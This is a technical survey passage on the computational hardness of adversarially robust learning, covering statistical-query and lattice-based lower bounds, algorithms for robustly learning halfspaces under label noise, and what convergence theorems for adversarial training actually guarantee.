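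The last step adds one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can now separate the classes, but an adversary with any radius above ρ can erase the difference. As in the task with the m-bit code, the learner fails at a radius far below the one at which a robust classifier exists.

The lower bound applies to statistical query algorithms, which receive only approximate averages over the data. To learn a robust classifier, they need a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even if every answer is correct to within 2^(−d^(cγ)) for some constant c > 0. Estimating an average to precision τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so a polynomial-size sample could not provide such precise answers. A learner with unlimited time could succeed with a number of examples proportional to d.

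The proof uses an exponentially large family of hidden subspaces that are nearly perpendicular. Because the first m moments match, the distributions for any two subspaces are almost uncorrelated. Any given query therefore has nearly the same answer as for a plain Gaussian, for all but a tiny share of the subspaces. Each query can return the plain Gaussian answer for both classes, which rules out only a few candidate subspaces.

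### The error that the Gaussian task excludes

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn give three versions of the robust error they rule out for efficient learners. It is 0.01 for each class in their main theorem and 0.1 in a later passage. In the conclusion, they say that even accuracy slightly better than chance is hard to achieve. These differences matter because ruling out an error of 0.01 would leave open whether an efficient learner with an error of 0.2 exists.

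The proof supports the strongest of these statements. Suppose the adversary sets the extra coordinate to 0 in both classes. The share of inputs that the learned classifier then labels positive is an average, so a query could measure it. For nearly every choice of the hidden subspace, this average is almost the same in both classes. For example, if the classifier labels 70% of one class positive, it also labels about 70% of the other class positive, so its error rates in the two classes add up to about 1. The robust error on balanced data is therefore at least 1/2 minus a tiny amount.

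### Learners that use single examples

A statistical query bound does not cover learners that use individual examples, such as the nearest-neighbour rule. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn expect this rule to fail too, because distances to the examples of either class follow almost the same distribution. They also point out that the only known problems with both an exponential statistical query bound and a polynomial-time algorithm involve linear equations over finite fields. They therefore think an efficient algorithm for their real-valued task would be a remarkable breakthrough.

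*Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) later gave a real-valued exception, an efficient algorithm that finds a hidden direction if the distribution along it is discrete. Suppose the coordinates along the hidden direction are whole numbers. Any d + 1 examples in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, and their hidden coordinates satisfy the same relation. LLL, a method that finds short vectors in lattices, can recover these whole numbers, and solving a system of linear equations then gives the hidden direction.

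*SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024) extends the statistical query bound to discrete distributions of this kind, so LLL beats every efficient statistical query algorithm on these problems. But LLL needs nearly exact data. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and Kane tolerates only noise exponentially small in d, while the bumps in the classification task have width of order 1/m, which is only polynomially small. The algorithm therefore does not solve that task, but its success on the discrete problems makes a statistical query bound alone weaker evidence of hardness than it seemed in 2018.

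### Evidence from lattices

*Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) proves hardness for all efficient algorithms on a close relative of the Gaussian task. The inputs have n dimensions and are Gaussian except along one hidden direction, where they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers about 1/γ apart. Here γ is not the exponent above, and it must be at least 2√n. An efficient algorithm that distinguished these inputs from plain Gaussian ones would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating certain lattice problems in the worst case, such as finding the length of the shortest vector. Modern cryptography relies on these problems being hard.

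This argument's reliance on quantum computing was a weakness, because a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems could exist even if ordinary computers cannot solve them efficiently. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) removes this reliance through a reduction from learning with errors (LWE), a standard problem in cryptography for which there was already non-quantum evidence of hardness.

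Bruna and colleagues state that their work answers an open question from the paper on the Gaussian task, and a short argument connects the two. In the full version of their problem, each Gaussian input comes with a noisy number between 0 and 1 that gives its position between two neighbouring layers. No efficient algorithm can distinguish these numbers from random ones. We get a classification task by keeping only the inputs whose number is close to 0 or 1/2 and treating these two groups as the classes. If the numbers were random, the class would be unrelated to the input, and every classifier would be wrong half the time. A learner with an error noticeably below 1/2 could therefore be used to distinguish the numbers from random ones.

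This extends the hardness from statistical query algorithms to all efficient learners, again for every error noticeably below 1/2. However, the radius is smaller than in the Gaussian task, which allows any constant radius and, with less precise queries, one that grows slowly with d. With one hidden direction, layers of opposite classes are at most about 1/(4√n) apart. Bruna and colleagues extend their proof to many hidden directions, which increases the distance between neighbouring components to about 1.

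Wider layers would allow more robustness but be easier to detect. If γ grows more slowly than √n, the variance along the hidden direction differs enough from the variance in other directions that an algorithm can find that direction in time about exp(γ²), which is less than exponential in n. Without noise, LLL again solves the problem in polynomial time.

*Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) lists several later uses of these layered distributions, including undetectable backdoors in machine learning models and proofs that halfspaces are hard to learn in the agnostic setting.

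### When examples run out instead of time

On all the tasks so far, a learner with unlimited computing time would succeed with a modest number of examples. On monotone conjunctions, a learner would fail even then, by the result of Gourdeau and colleagues from the first section, which uses the moved-label definition of robust error.

Suppose the inputs are strings of 1,000 random bits and the target requires 40 particular bits to equal one. Only about one string in a trillion is positive, so a million examples will almost certainly all be negative. Two such conjunctions with no bits in common would then produce the same labeled examples, so the learner could not determine which one is the target.

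On slightly more than half of all inputs, at least 20 of the second conjunction's 40 bits are already one, so an adversary who can flip 20 bits can set the rest to one. At the new point, the second conjunction is true and the first is almost certainly false, so whichever label a classifier gives this point is wrong for one of the two targets. Averaged over the two targets, the classifier's robust error is at least 1/4. Gourdeau and colleagues use rougher estimates and state a bound of 0.1.

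The same idea rules out far larger errors if the adversary can flip as many bits as the conjunction contains. Let the adversary flip 40 bits, and divide the 1,000 bits among 25 conjunctions of 40 bits each. From almost every input, the adversary can reach 25 points, each of which makes a different conjunction true and the other 24 false. For each such input, a classifier can agree with at most one conjunction on all 25 points, so its average robust error over the 25 targets is at least about 24/25, or 96%. This extension is not in the paper, and as n grows it rules out every constant error below 1.

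Such high errors are possible under the moved-label definition because even the trivial classifier, which always answers "negative", is wrong wherever the adversary can make the conjunction true. Under the original-label definition, the same classifier has a robust error of only 2^−40 on this data, because almost every natural input is negative. The lower bound therefore depends on requiring the classifier to match the true rule on altered inputs.

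The difficulty disappears if the adversary can flip only a few bits. With 5 flips, the adversary can make a 40-bit conjunction true only if at least 35 of its bits are already one. This happens for fewer than one input in a million, so always answering "negative" is good enough. A shorter conjunction of 10 bits is true for about one string in a thousand, so the learner soon sees positive examples and can find the rule by keeping only the bits that equal one in all of them. This explains why the limit for efficient learning is a number of flips proportional to log n.

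The learner can also solve the problem if it may ask for the label of any string it chooses. It can start with the string of all ones, which is always positive, and set one bit at a time to zero. The label changes exactly when that bit belongs to the conjunction, so 1,000 questions identify the rule. Such questions don't help with a pseudorandom function, because its values at new words stay unpredictable to an efficient learner however many other values it has asked for.

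## Halfspaces with noisy labels: when a looser error target saves time

Halfspaces are easy to learn robustly if some halfspace has robust error zero, since a linear program can then find a halfspace that meets any allowed error. A few wrong labels can break this method, because there may no longer be a halfspace that satisfies all of the program's inequalities. The learner then has to work out which examples to leave out, and the time this takes depends on how close its robust error must be to that of the best halfspace.

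The strict agnostic target from the first section is OPT + ε for every ε above zero, where OPT is the best halfspace's robust error at radius r. A looser target allows a multiple of OPT, such as 1.1 · OPT + ε. If OPT is 5%, the factor of 1.1 adds only half a percentage point. Multiples are useful only while OPT is small. If OPT is 30%, a learner allowed twice OPT has a target of 60%, which it can meet by returning the trivial classifier.

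### Wrong labels and corrupted data

Under adversarial label noise, also called the agnostic setting, any of the labels may be wrong, in whatever pattern hurts the learner most. Under random label noise, each label is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others. In both cases, the adversary who perturbs inputs acts only after training.

A separate literature uses "robust" for learners that withstand corrupted training data. Under malicious noise, for example, an adversary replaces a share of the training examples, including their inputs, but the test inputs are unchanged. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) studies this problem, and *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) belongs to the same literature. Success in this setting does not guarantee any accuracy on perturbed inputs.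 If every test input lies on the correct side of the boundary at a distance of 0.001, the classifier has zero error by that literature's standard, but its robust error at r = 0.01 is 100%.

### Without a margin, even weak learning is hard

Adversarial label noise makes even ordinary learning of halfspaces hard. Feldman and co-authors (2006) and Guruswami and Raghavendra (2009) proved that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace with error noticeably below 1/2, even if some halfspace classifies 99% of the examples correctly. Under an assumption about random constraint problems, Daniely (2016) showed that learning remains hard even if the learner may output any efficient classifier.

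Rescaling the data shows that robust learning is hard too. Multiplying all coordinates of a finite data set from one of these proofs by a very large number moves the points so far from the best halfspace's boundary that an adversary with radius r cannot push any of them across. Each halfspace keeps its ordinary error if its threshold is multiplied by the same number, so OPT equals the best ordinary error. Since robust error is never below ordinary error, an efficient learner with robust error 0.49 would also solve the original problem. The multiplier needs only polynomially many digits, so the rescaled data can still be written down quickly.

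This argument fails if all inputs have length at most 1 and the running time is allowed to grow with 1/r, as the next results assume.

### What a slightly looser multiple saves

*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) gives a proper learner for perturbations measured in a p-norm, where p = 2 is Euclidean distance. Its output has robust error at most (1 + τ) · OPT + ε at radius (1 − ν)r, where OPT is measured at the full radius r. For ν = 0.1, the radius loss is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11.

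The learner builds on an online algorithm, which receives examples one at a time and updates its halfspace after each mistake. Here a mistake means that the halfspace is not robust on the example at the smaller radius. If some halfspace is robust at radius r on every example it receives, the online algorithm makes at most M mistakes in total. Noisy data contain examples on which even the best halfspace fails, and these could lead it astray. The learner therefore guesses which examples are safe to use:

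1. Run the online algorithm on a list of examples, which is empty at first, to get a halfspace.
2. Find all training examples on which this halfspace is not robust at the smaller radius.
3. With probability 1/2, or if there are no such examples, stop and return the halfspace.
4. Otherwise, add one of these examples to the list at random and start again, for at most M + 1 rounds.

Suppose the best halfspace fails on 500 of 10,000 examples and τ = 0.1. A halfspace that misses the target fails on more than 550 examples, and the best halfspace is robust on more than 50 of those. A random draw from the failures therefore picks a safe example, one on which the best halfspace is robust, with probability at least 1/11. If every draw is safe, the online algorithm can fail in at most M rounds, so the learner returns a halfspace that meets the target.

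Each run succeeds with probability at least (τ/4)^(M + 1). The learner repeats the procedure often enough to expect a success and keeps the halfspace with the fewest robust mistakes. The table assumes M = 10.

| τ | Robust error allowed if OPT = 5%, before adding ε | Chance of a safe draw, at least | Repetitions, (4/τ)^11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.05% | 1% | 4 · 10²⁸ |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 9% | 4 · 10¹⁷ |
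| 0.5 | 7.5% | 33% | 9 · 10⁹ |

For a fixed p, M is at most of order p/(ν²r²). The running time is therefore (1/τ)^(O(p/(ν²r²))) times a polynomial in n/ε, where n is the number of coordinates. Raising τ from 0.01 to 0.1 takes the square root of the first factor, because 100 is 10 squared. A factor of 10⁴⁰ would fall to 10²⁰. (The repetitions in the table fall by somewhat less because of the constant 4.)

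Giving up radius saves even more time. Doubling ν from 0.1 to 0.2 divides the exponent by four, which reduces the factor to its fourth root. Even so, these running times are far too long to be practical. With p = 2 and r = ν = 0.1, p/(ν²r²) is 20,000.

The formula also shows how the strict target increases the running time. Since OPT is at most 1, setting τ = ε gives a robust error of at most OPT + 2ε. The factor then becomes (1/ε)^(O(p/(ν²r²))), so ε appears under the large exponent, whereas for a fixed τ it appears only in the polynomial part.

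An earlier paper by the same three researchers suggests that this difference is real, at least for proper learners and Euclidean distance. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) shows that a learner for OPT + ε, run with r of order 1/√k, could be used to find k mutually connected vertices in a graph. If the learner's running time were a polynomial in n and 1/ε times any function of r, it would solve this clique problem faster than most researchers believe possible. The paper gives an algorithm with this kind of running time for 1.01 · OPT + ε.

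Learning with a small τ seemed slow partly because of the algorithm used. In the 2019 algorithm, the exponent in the running time grows like 1/(τr²), because the learner guesses up to 8/(τr²) directions in total as it moves towards the best halfspace. The 2020 algorithm replaced 1/τ with log(1/τ). At τ = 0.01, this reduces a factor of 100 in the exponent to about 5 to 7, depending on the base of the logarithm.

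### Why the maximum norm costs more

In the maximum (ℓ∞) norm, the usual choice for images, the bound on M is of order log n/(ν²r²), where n is the number of coordinates. The running time becomes n^(O(log(1/τ)/(ν²r²))) times a polynomial in 1/ε. For fixed r, τ and ν this is still polynomial in n, but the degree grows like 1/r², whereas for Euclidean distance it does not depend on r.

The CIFAR-10 experiments in the section on boosting used a radius of 8 out of 255 brightness levels. If brightness runs from −1 to 1, r is 0.063 and 1/r² is about 254. Each image has 3,072 coordinates, and 3,072²⁵⁴ has 886 digits, even before including the constants in the exponent.

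Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that proper learners cannot avoid this kind of growth if even approximate versions of 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, take exponential time. Under that assumption, for some small constant ν, no proper learner can reach 1.5 · OPT + ε in time n^(o(1/r²)), even when the running time is allowed extra factors of a polynomial in 1/ε and any function of r.

The proof starts from a puzzle in which each of k nodes must get one of many labels so that neighbouring choices agree. Trying all combinations takes time of order n^k, and under the assumption no algorithm is much faster. In the learning problem, each possible choice of label for a node has its own coordinate. The intended halfspace puts a weight of 1/(2k) on each node's chosen coordinate and 1/2 on one extra coordinate.

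Tests with random signs check whether the choices agree. Suppose there are 100 nodes in groups of four, and each weight is 0.005. If the four choices in a group agree, a test gives them the same sign, so they act as one weight of 0.02. The sum of these 25 weights with random signs has a typical size of 0.02 · √25 = 0.1. If no choices agree, the test adds 100 separate weights, and the typical size is 0.005 · √100 = 0.05. The halfspace with agreeing choices is therefore robust at a larger radius on many of the tests. This radius r is of order 1/√k, so k is of order 1/r² and n^k becomes n^(O(1/r²)).

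Under the paper's parameters, these tests have a total probability of at most 0.00025/n, which is less than one in three million for n = 784. The other examples only ensure that the weights have roughly the intended form. Any choice of one label per node, right or wrong, gives a halfspace that is robust on all of these other examples at the full radius. A learner with a fixed ε such as 0.01 can therefore ignore the puzzle and return any of these halfspaces. Diakonikolas and colleagues do not mention this, but it follows directly from their construction. As in the basic reduction for quadratic classifiers, the hardness comes from a tiny part of the data, so the proof leaves open whether a fixed ε allows much faster learning.

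The proof also stops working for multiples of 2 or more. A random sum is about as likely to be negative as positive, so even the intended halfspace fails on at least half of the tests. A halfspace that fails on every test therefore has at most twice the intended halfspace's error. It is not known whether a multiple of 2 can save much time in the maximum norm. The case where the learner needs only a low ordinary error, without robustness, is also open.

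### Larger multiples of OPT

For Euclidean distance, the 2019 paper also covers larger multiples of OPT. Its algorithm reaches α · OPT + ε in time (1/ε)^(1/(αr)²), ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent, times a polynomial in n. The error guarantee holds at radius 0.99r. For multiples up to 2, another algorithm in the paper replaces the power of 1/ε with a different factor, which is about 2^(1/r²) at a multiple of 2. The table uses r = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 and again leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only how fast the running time falls as α grows.

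| Multiple of OPT | Robust error allowed if OPT = 2%, before adding ε | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 10³⁰ |
| 3 | 6% | 10²² |
| 5 | 10% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 20% | 10² |

The running time is polynomial once the multiple reaches about 1/r. For ordinary error, the perceptron, a simple learning rule from the 1950s, achieves this multiple. A weak robust learner with the constant 1/4 therefore exists as long as OPT is below roughly r/4, or 2.5% for r = 0.1. The guarantee soon becomes worthless with more noise, because at an OPT of 5%, ten times OPT is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

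Loosening the error target by a constant multiple does not remove the exponential dependence on 1/r. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that for any constant multiple, a proper learner's running time must contain a factor of about 2^(1/r²), up to lower-order terms in the exponent, assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time even for randomized algorithms. The bound holds even if the output needs only low ordinary error, so dropping the robustness requirement on the output does not avoid it. Under a different conjecture about approximation, even a multiple of (1/r)^c cannot be achieved in polynomial time for some constant c > 0. The multiple at which the problem becomes easy therefore lies between a small power of 1/r and 1/r itself.

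Improper learners can be faster when only ordinary error matters. Earlier algorithms reach OPT + ε in time of about 2^(1/r), and allowing a larger multiple of OPT shrinks the exponent in proportion. For r = 0.1, the time to reach OPT + ε falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰, again ignoring constants and logarithms. But these algorithms' outputs have no guarantee against perturbed inputs, and the number of examples they need is exponential in 1/r, whereas proper learning needs only about 1/(ε²r²). Whether improper learners can be much faster at robust learning is an open question.

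NeurIPS reviewers (2019) called the paper technically strong but wrote that the problem and algorithms appear "largely irrelevant to practice". The large exponents support this criticism, but they do not make the comparison between error targets less informative.

### Random label noise

Learning no longer takes exponential time if the wrong labels are random. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) assumes that some halfspace has zero robust error before the noise, and that each label is then wrong with a fixed probability below 1/2, the noise rate. If the noise rate is 10%, this halfspace has a robust error of 10%, because it disagrees with exactly the wrong labels, and no classifier can do better. The paper's learner reaches the strict target OPT + ε, which here is the noise rate plus ε, in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/r.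 The time also grows as the noise rate approaches 1/2.

The learner minimizes a convex loss, a penalty whose average has no local minima that could trap a search. Let s be an example's distance from the boundary, positive on the side that matches its label. For 10% noise, the loss is essentially 0.9 · (1 − s/r) up to s = r and 0.1 · (1 − s/r) beyond it, so it becomes negative, but falls more slowly, when an example is far on the correct side. The table shows the average loss for an input at different distances from the boundary, positive on the side of its true label.

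| Distance | Loss if the label is right (90%) | Loss if the label is wrong (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2r | −0.1 | 2.7 | 0.18 |
| r | 0 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| r/2 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| −r | 1.8 | 0 | 1.62 |

The average is lowest for inputs that are at least r inside the correct side, and it does not depend on how far inside they are. Without the bonus, a wrong label would cost more the farther an input lies from the boundary, and a few distant inputs with wrong labels could pull the halfspace out of place. The bonus cancels this effect because every input has the same chance of a wrong label. An adversary who chooses the wrong labels could put them all on distant inputs, and the cancellation would fail. (In the actual algorithm, the bonus is slightly larger, so the average keeps falling a little beyond r.)

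The main theorem states robustness at the full radius r, but the proof establishes it only at r/2, which Montasser and colleagues say they can improve to (1 − c)r for any constant c > 0. As with adversarial noise, the efficient algorithm therefore guarantees robustness only at a radius slightly smaller than r.

### Inputs that resemble a Gaussian

Restricting the distribution of inputs also helps, even if an adversary chooses which labels are wrong. Lange and Vasilyan assume that the inputs have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction, a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave, so it has a single peak) and tails about as thin as a Gaussian's. These assumptions cover the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a suitably scaled cube. The adversary can move an input a Euclidean distance of at most r.

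Such an input typically has length √n. Shrinking the inputs to length 1 for the earlier algorithms would also shrink the radius to r/√n. Lange and Vasilyan describe the resulting running times as exponential in √n. Inserting r/√n into the 2020 formula gives an even worse running time, with an exponent of order n/r².

On these distributions, every halfspace is robust on most inputs. If the inputs are Gaussian and r = 0.1, 8% of them lie within r of a boundary through the origin. In general, this share is at most proportional to r. Since some inputs always lie that close to the boundary, no halfspace through the origin has zero robust error, and the realizable case does not arise for these halfspaces.

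The learner must output a classifier with ordinary error at most opt + O(ε), where lowercase opt is the lowest ordinary error of any halfspace. The share of inputs within r of a point that the classifier labels differently must also be O(r + ε). (One informal version of the theorem gives O(r), but the abstract and the detailed statement give O(r + ε).) The robust error is at most the sum of these two quantities, so making ε smaller does not remove the term proportional to r from the bound. A halfspace would generally have such a term as well.

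The running time is n^(1/ε²), ignoring logarithms in the exponent. This is polynomial in n for any fixed ε, but the degree grows as ε shrinks, from 25 at ε = 0.2 to 100 at ε = 0.1. Known lower bounds for statistical query algorithms match this running time up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Such algorithms can therefore achieve a fixed constant ε in polynomial time, but none runs in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε. The strict requirement is thus harder to meet than the relaxed one on a natural problem.

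A proper learner, which outputs a halfspace, would need no extra step to make its output robust. For Gaussian inputs, the best known proper algorithm with error opt + ε takes time n^(O(1/ε⁴)), so the exponent is of order 10,000 at ε = 0.1. For the wider family of distributions, Lange and Vasilyan know of no proper algorithm that is much faster than exponential in n. They therefore use an improper learner and then make its output robust.

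Lange and Vasilyan cite a polynomial-time proper algorithm that reaches the looser target of (1 + τ) · opt + ε, for any constant τ > 0, when the halfspaces pass through the origin and the inputs are Gaussian. The algorithm outputs a halfspace, so its robust error exceeds its standard error by at most 0.8r. Reaching a constant multiple of opt therefore doesn't require exponential time on Gaussian inputs, as it does in the worst case.

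### Making a polynomial classifier robust

The standard improper method fits a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² to the labels and classifies each input by whether the polynomial's value exceeds a threshold. The resulting classifier can be far from robust. For example, the sign of the product x₁x₂…x₁₀₀ changes whenever one of the 100 coordinates crosses zero. At least one coordinate lies within 0.01 of zero for 55% of Gaussian inputs, so an adversary with r = 0.01 can change the answer on those inputs. The same adversary can change the answer of a halfspace through the origin on 0.8% of inputs.

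Lange and Vasilyan add three steps to the standard method.

The algorithm first restricts which polynomials the fit may use. The probability that a small random perturbation changes the polynomial's answer must be low on average across inputs, and it may be very high for only a small share of them. Suitable versions of both conditions are convex, so an efficient convex program can still find the best polynomial. A known polynomial approximation of the best halfspace satisfies both conditions and has low error.

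The second step chooses the threshold. On average, a random threshold satisfies the bounds on error and on the two perturbation measures, but perhaps no single threshold satisfies all three. Some weighted mixture of four thresholds always does, and a linear program finds it. To turn the mixture into one classifier, the algorithm cuts the space into four parallel slabs along a random direction and uses a different threshold in each. The classifier's output may change at each cut, so there must be few cuts. Averaging about 1/ε² random thresholds would be simpler but would need too many slabs.

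The last step smooths the classifier. For each input, the algorithm estimates how often a random perturbation changes the answer, and reverses the answer if this happens too often. An input whose answer differs from nearly all those around it therefore gets the surrounding answer. The first step made such inputs rare, so the reversals add little error. Smoothing also extends the classifier's resistance from random perturbations to adversarial ones, because a small change to an input can alter the corrected answer only if random perturbations already had a noticeable effect there, and few inputs are like this.

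The form of the final classifier also makes its robustness easy to check. If randomness does not make efficient algorithms more powerful, as is commonly assumed, an efficient test can reject every input on which the classifier is not robust and accept all but an O(r + ε) fraction of inputs. The hardness proofs for quadratic classifiers depended on such a check being infeasible.

### What the 2026 lower bound excludes

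*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) limits how small ε can be in polynomial time for halfspaces through the origin, with Gaussian inputs and adversarial label noise. If learning with errors (LWE), the cryptographic problem from the previous section, takes nearly exponential time, then for any constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can reach ordinary error opt + 1/(log n)^(1/2 + c). Earlier work had proved the same bound only for general halfspaces, which need not pass through the origin.

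The excluded error term, 1/√(log n), shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is still 0.27 for a million coordinates and falls to 0.1 only when n is about 10⁴³. The theorem is asymptotic and does not exclude any particular error at a given n. It is also consistent with the polynomial-time algorithms for every constant ε. An additive error of order 1/√(log n) is possible in quasi-polynomial time.

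The theorem concerns ordinary error, but it extends to robust error when the radius r is small. At most a fraction 0.8r of Gaussian inputs lies within r of a boundary through the origin, so OPT is at most opt + 0.8r. A learner with robust error OPT + ε therefore has ordinary error at most opt + 0.8r + ε. If r and ε are both well below the excluded term, such a learner cannot run in polynomial time under the same assumption.

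Huang and Juba's proof builds on the difficulty of distinguishing labels that are pure coin tosses from labels that a hidden halfspace predicts slightly better than chance. The halfspace's advantage over chance must shrink as n grows, since otherwise the known algorithms for constant ε would tell the two cases apart. So opt approaches 1/2 on these data, and any fixed multiple of it above 1 eventually exceeds 1/2. A learner whose target is 1.1 · opt + ε can then meet it by guessing, so the lower bound does not conflict with the polynomial-time algorithms for constant multiples.

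## What adversarial training guarantees and what error it reaches

The learners in the previous sections depend on the simple form of halfspaces and quadratic polynomials. Adversarial training works with any neural network, but its guarantees are weaker. For a network f with weights θ, it tries to find

min over θ of the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over perturbations d of size at most r of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ].

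The loss L is usually cross-entropy, which is high when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label. The adversary tries to solve the inner maximization problem, and the learner tries to solve the outer minimization problem.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual settings for CIFAR-10, where r is 8 out of 255 brightness levels. Each training step begins with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random perturbation. In each of ten rounds, PGD moves every colour value by 2 levels in the direction that increases the loss, then brings any value more than 8 levels from the original back to that limit. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. With the attack, each training step takes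 about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### What the attack can miss

For neural networks, gradient steps may fail to solve either problem exactly. The training loss stays high when they fail on the outer problem, but a failure on the inner problem is not visible in the loss, because an attack that misses every damaging perturbation produces the same low loss as an attack on a robust network.

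This can happen even with a single coordinate. Suppose the classifier is sgn(1 − 5x − 100x²), the input is x = 0 with a positive label, and r = 0.1. At x = 0.1 the value is −0.5, so a damaging perturbation exists. But the value peaks at x = −0.025, so an attack that starts to the left of this point moves further left and stops at x = −0.1, where the value is still 0.5. If the start is uniformly random between −0.1 and 0.1, the attack fails 37.5% of the time.

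Five random starts reduce the chance of missing the attack to less than 1%. Random starts give no such assurance for an image with thousands of coordinates, because finding the best perturbation is NP-hard even for quadratic classifiers. The loss that PGD finds is therefore only a lower bound on the true robust loss. A convergence theorem has to account for this gap, for example by assuming a perfect attack or by guaranteeing robustness only against the attack used in training.

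### Guarantees on the training data

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that adversarial training with any attack brings a wide enough network's loss against that attack to at most ε above the lowest true robust loss of any network with weights near the starting point. For two-layer networks, they also show that this lowest loss can be arbitrarily small if the perturbation sets of differently labelled examples do not overlap and a suitable robust function exists.

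The guarantee holds for every ε above zero, as a strong learner's would, but it covers the training loss, not the error on fresh inputs. It is also limited to the attack used in training. Gao and colleagues' definition of an attack includes one that leaves every input unchanged, and for that attack the theorem guarantees only a low ordinary training loss.

The networks must also be very wide. For ten layers and ε = 0.1, the width formula gives at least 10²³ units per layer, leaving out constants and a factor that grows with the allowed distance from the starting weights. In the two-layer result, the width is generally exponential in the input dimension. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduced the required width and running time to polynomial, again for the training loss.

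Fitting arbitrary labels robustly requires a larger model class than fitting them without robustness. Gao and colleagues show that robustly fitting any labels on n well-separated points in d dimensions requires a class with VC dimension at least of order nd. Without robustness, a VC dimension of about n log n is enough. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 coordinates each, these formulas give about 150 million and 540,000, ignoring constants. Real labels follow patterns, so the actual requirement may be lower.

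### Guarantees on new inputs

*Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) studies halfspaces under adversarial label noise. It uses an exact attack and requires inputs to be spread out roughly like a Gaussian. With cross-entropy loss and perturbations measured in Euclidean distance, adversarial training reaches a robust error of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors.

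The square root comes from a trade-off between two error terms, set by the margin γ that the proof requires around the boundary. Cross-entropy keeps growing as an example moves further onto the wrong side, so wrong labels contribute about OPT/γ to the bound. Inputs within γ of the boundary contribute about γ. The best choice is γ = √OPT, so if OPT is 1%, γ is 0.1 and both terms are 10%.

Zou and colleagues also analyse a loss that never exceeds 2, which limits the influence of a wrong label however far the input is from the boundary. With this loss, the robust error falls to a constant multiple of OPT if the best robust halfspace has ordinary error at most proportional to r.

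Both guarantees are weak because more data and training do not bring either bound down to OPT + ε. For halfspaces through the origin with Gaussian inputs, OPT is at least 8% at r = 0.1, so √OPT is at least 28%. In the maximum norm, the bound for cross-entropy also has factors that grow with the dimension. For 3,072 coordinates, even ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is below 1/2 only if OPT is below about 0.24%.

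The assumptions of the cross-entropy theorem also conflict in high dimensions when distance is Euclidean. The theorem requires every input to have length at most 1, but its limit on input density forces the variance in every direction above some constant. With enough dimensions, these variances add up to more than 1, which is impossible for inputs that short. The theorem for the bounded loss does not restrict input length.

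Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), assume that some halfspace separates the classes with a Euclidean margin γ larger than r. They analyse two-layer networks of any width with leaky ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and multiply negative ones by α, between 0 and 1. Their analysis also covers the attack, a version of PGD with a slightly modified loss.

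If α = 1, the network is a linear classifier. For inputs of length at most R, some classifier found during training has an expected robust error of at most 2ε after

128(R + r)² / ((γ − r)²ε²)

steps, each with a new example. With R = 1, γ = 0.2 and r = 0.1, a robust error of 10% takes up to 6.2 million steps. If r is 0.19, close to the margin, the bound rises to 725 million. Adversarial training is therefore a strong robust learner on this data, although linear programming already solves the same problem.

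For α below 1, a mistake counts in the theorem only if the network's output, after rescaling of the weights, is wrong by at least β. This β must be at least 2(1 − α)rκ√m, where m is the number of hidden units and κ is the size of the fixed output weights. Moving an input by r changes the rescaled output by at most rκ√m, so if α is 1/2 or less, no perturbation can turn a correct answer into a mistake that counts. For these values of α, which include typical ones such as 0.01, the theorem only limits mistakes the network already makes on unperturbed inputs.

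Mianjy and Arora point out that choosing a small enough κ makes β as small as desired. However, reducing κ also shrinks all outputs by the same factor, so the size of β relative to the outputs doesn't change.

A lemma in the proof gives a more useful guarantee. Whatever attack the training uses, the expected share of new inputs on which that attack succeeds eventually falls to 2ε or less. If the attack were perfect, this would be a strong guarantee for networks of any width.

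*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) proves that, given such a perfect attack, adversarial training of a shallow network can reach the lowest possible robust error if training stops early enough. The result holds for general data distributions and perturbation sets. This is a strong agnostic guarantee, but nobody knows how to carry out the attack efficiently for neural networks in general.

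### Theorems from 2026

Two recent theorems extend the analysis to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) considers synthetic data that combine a signal with noise. After adversarial training, the robust error exceeds the ordinary error by at most a term that grows with the radius and the model's complexity. At a fixed radius this is a weak guarantee, because the extra term does not vanish when the ordinary error is low.

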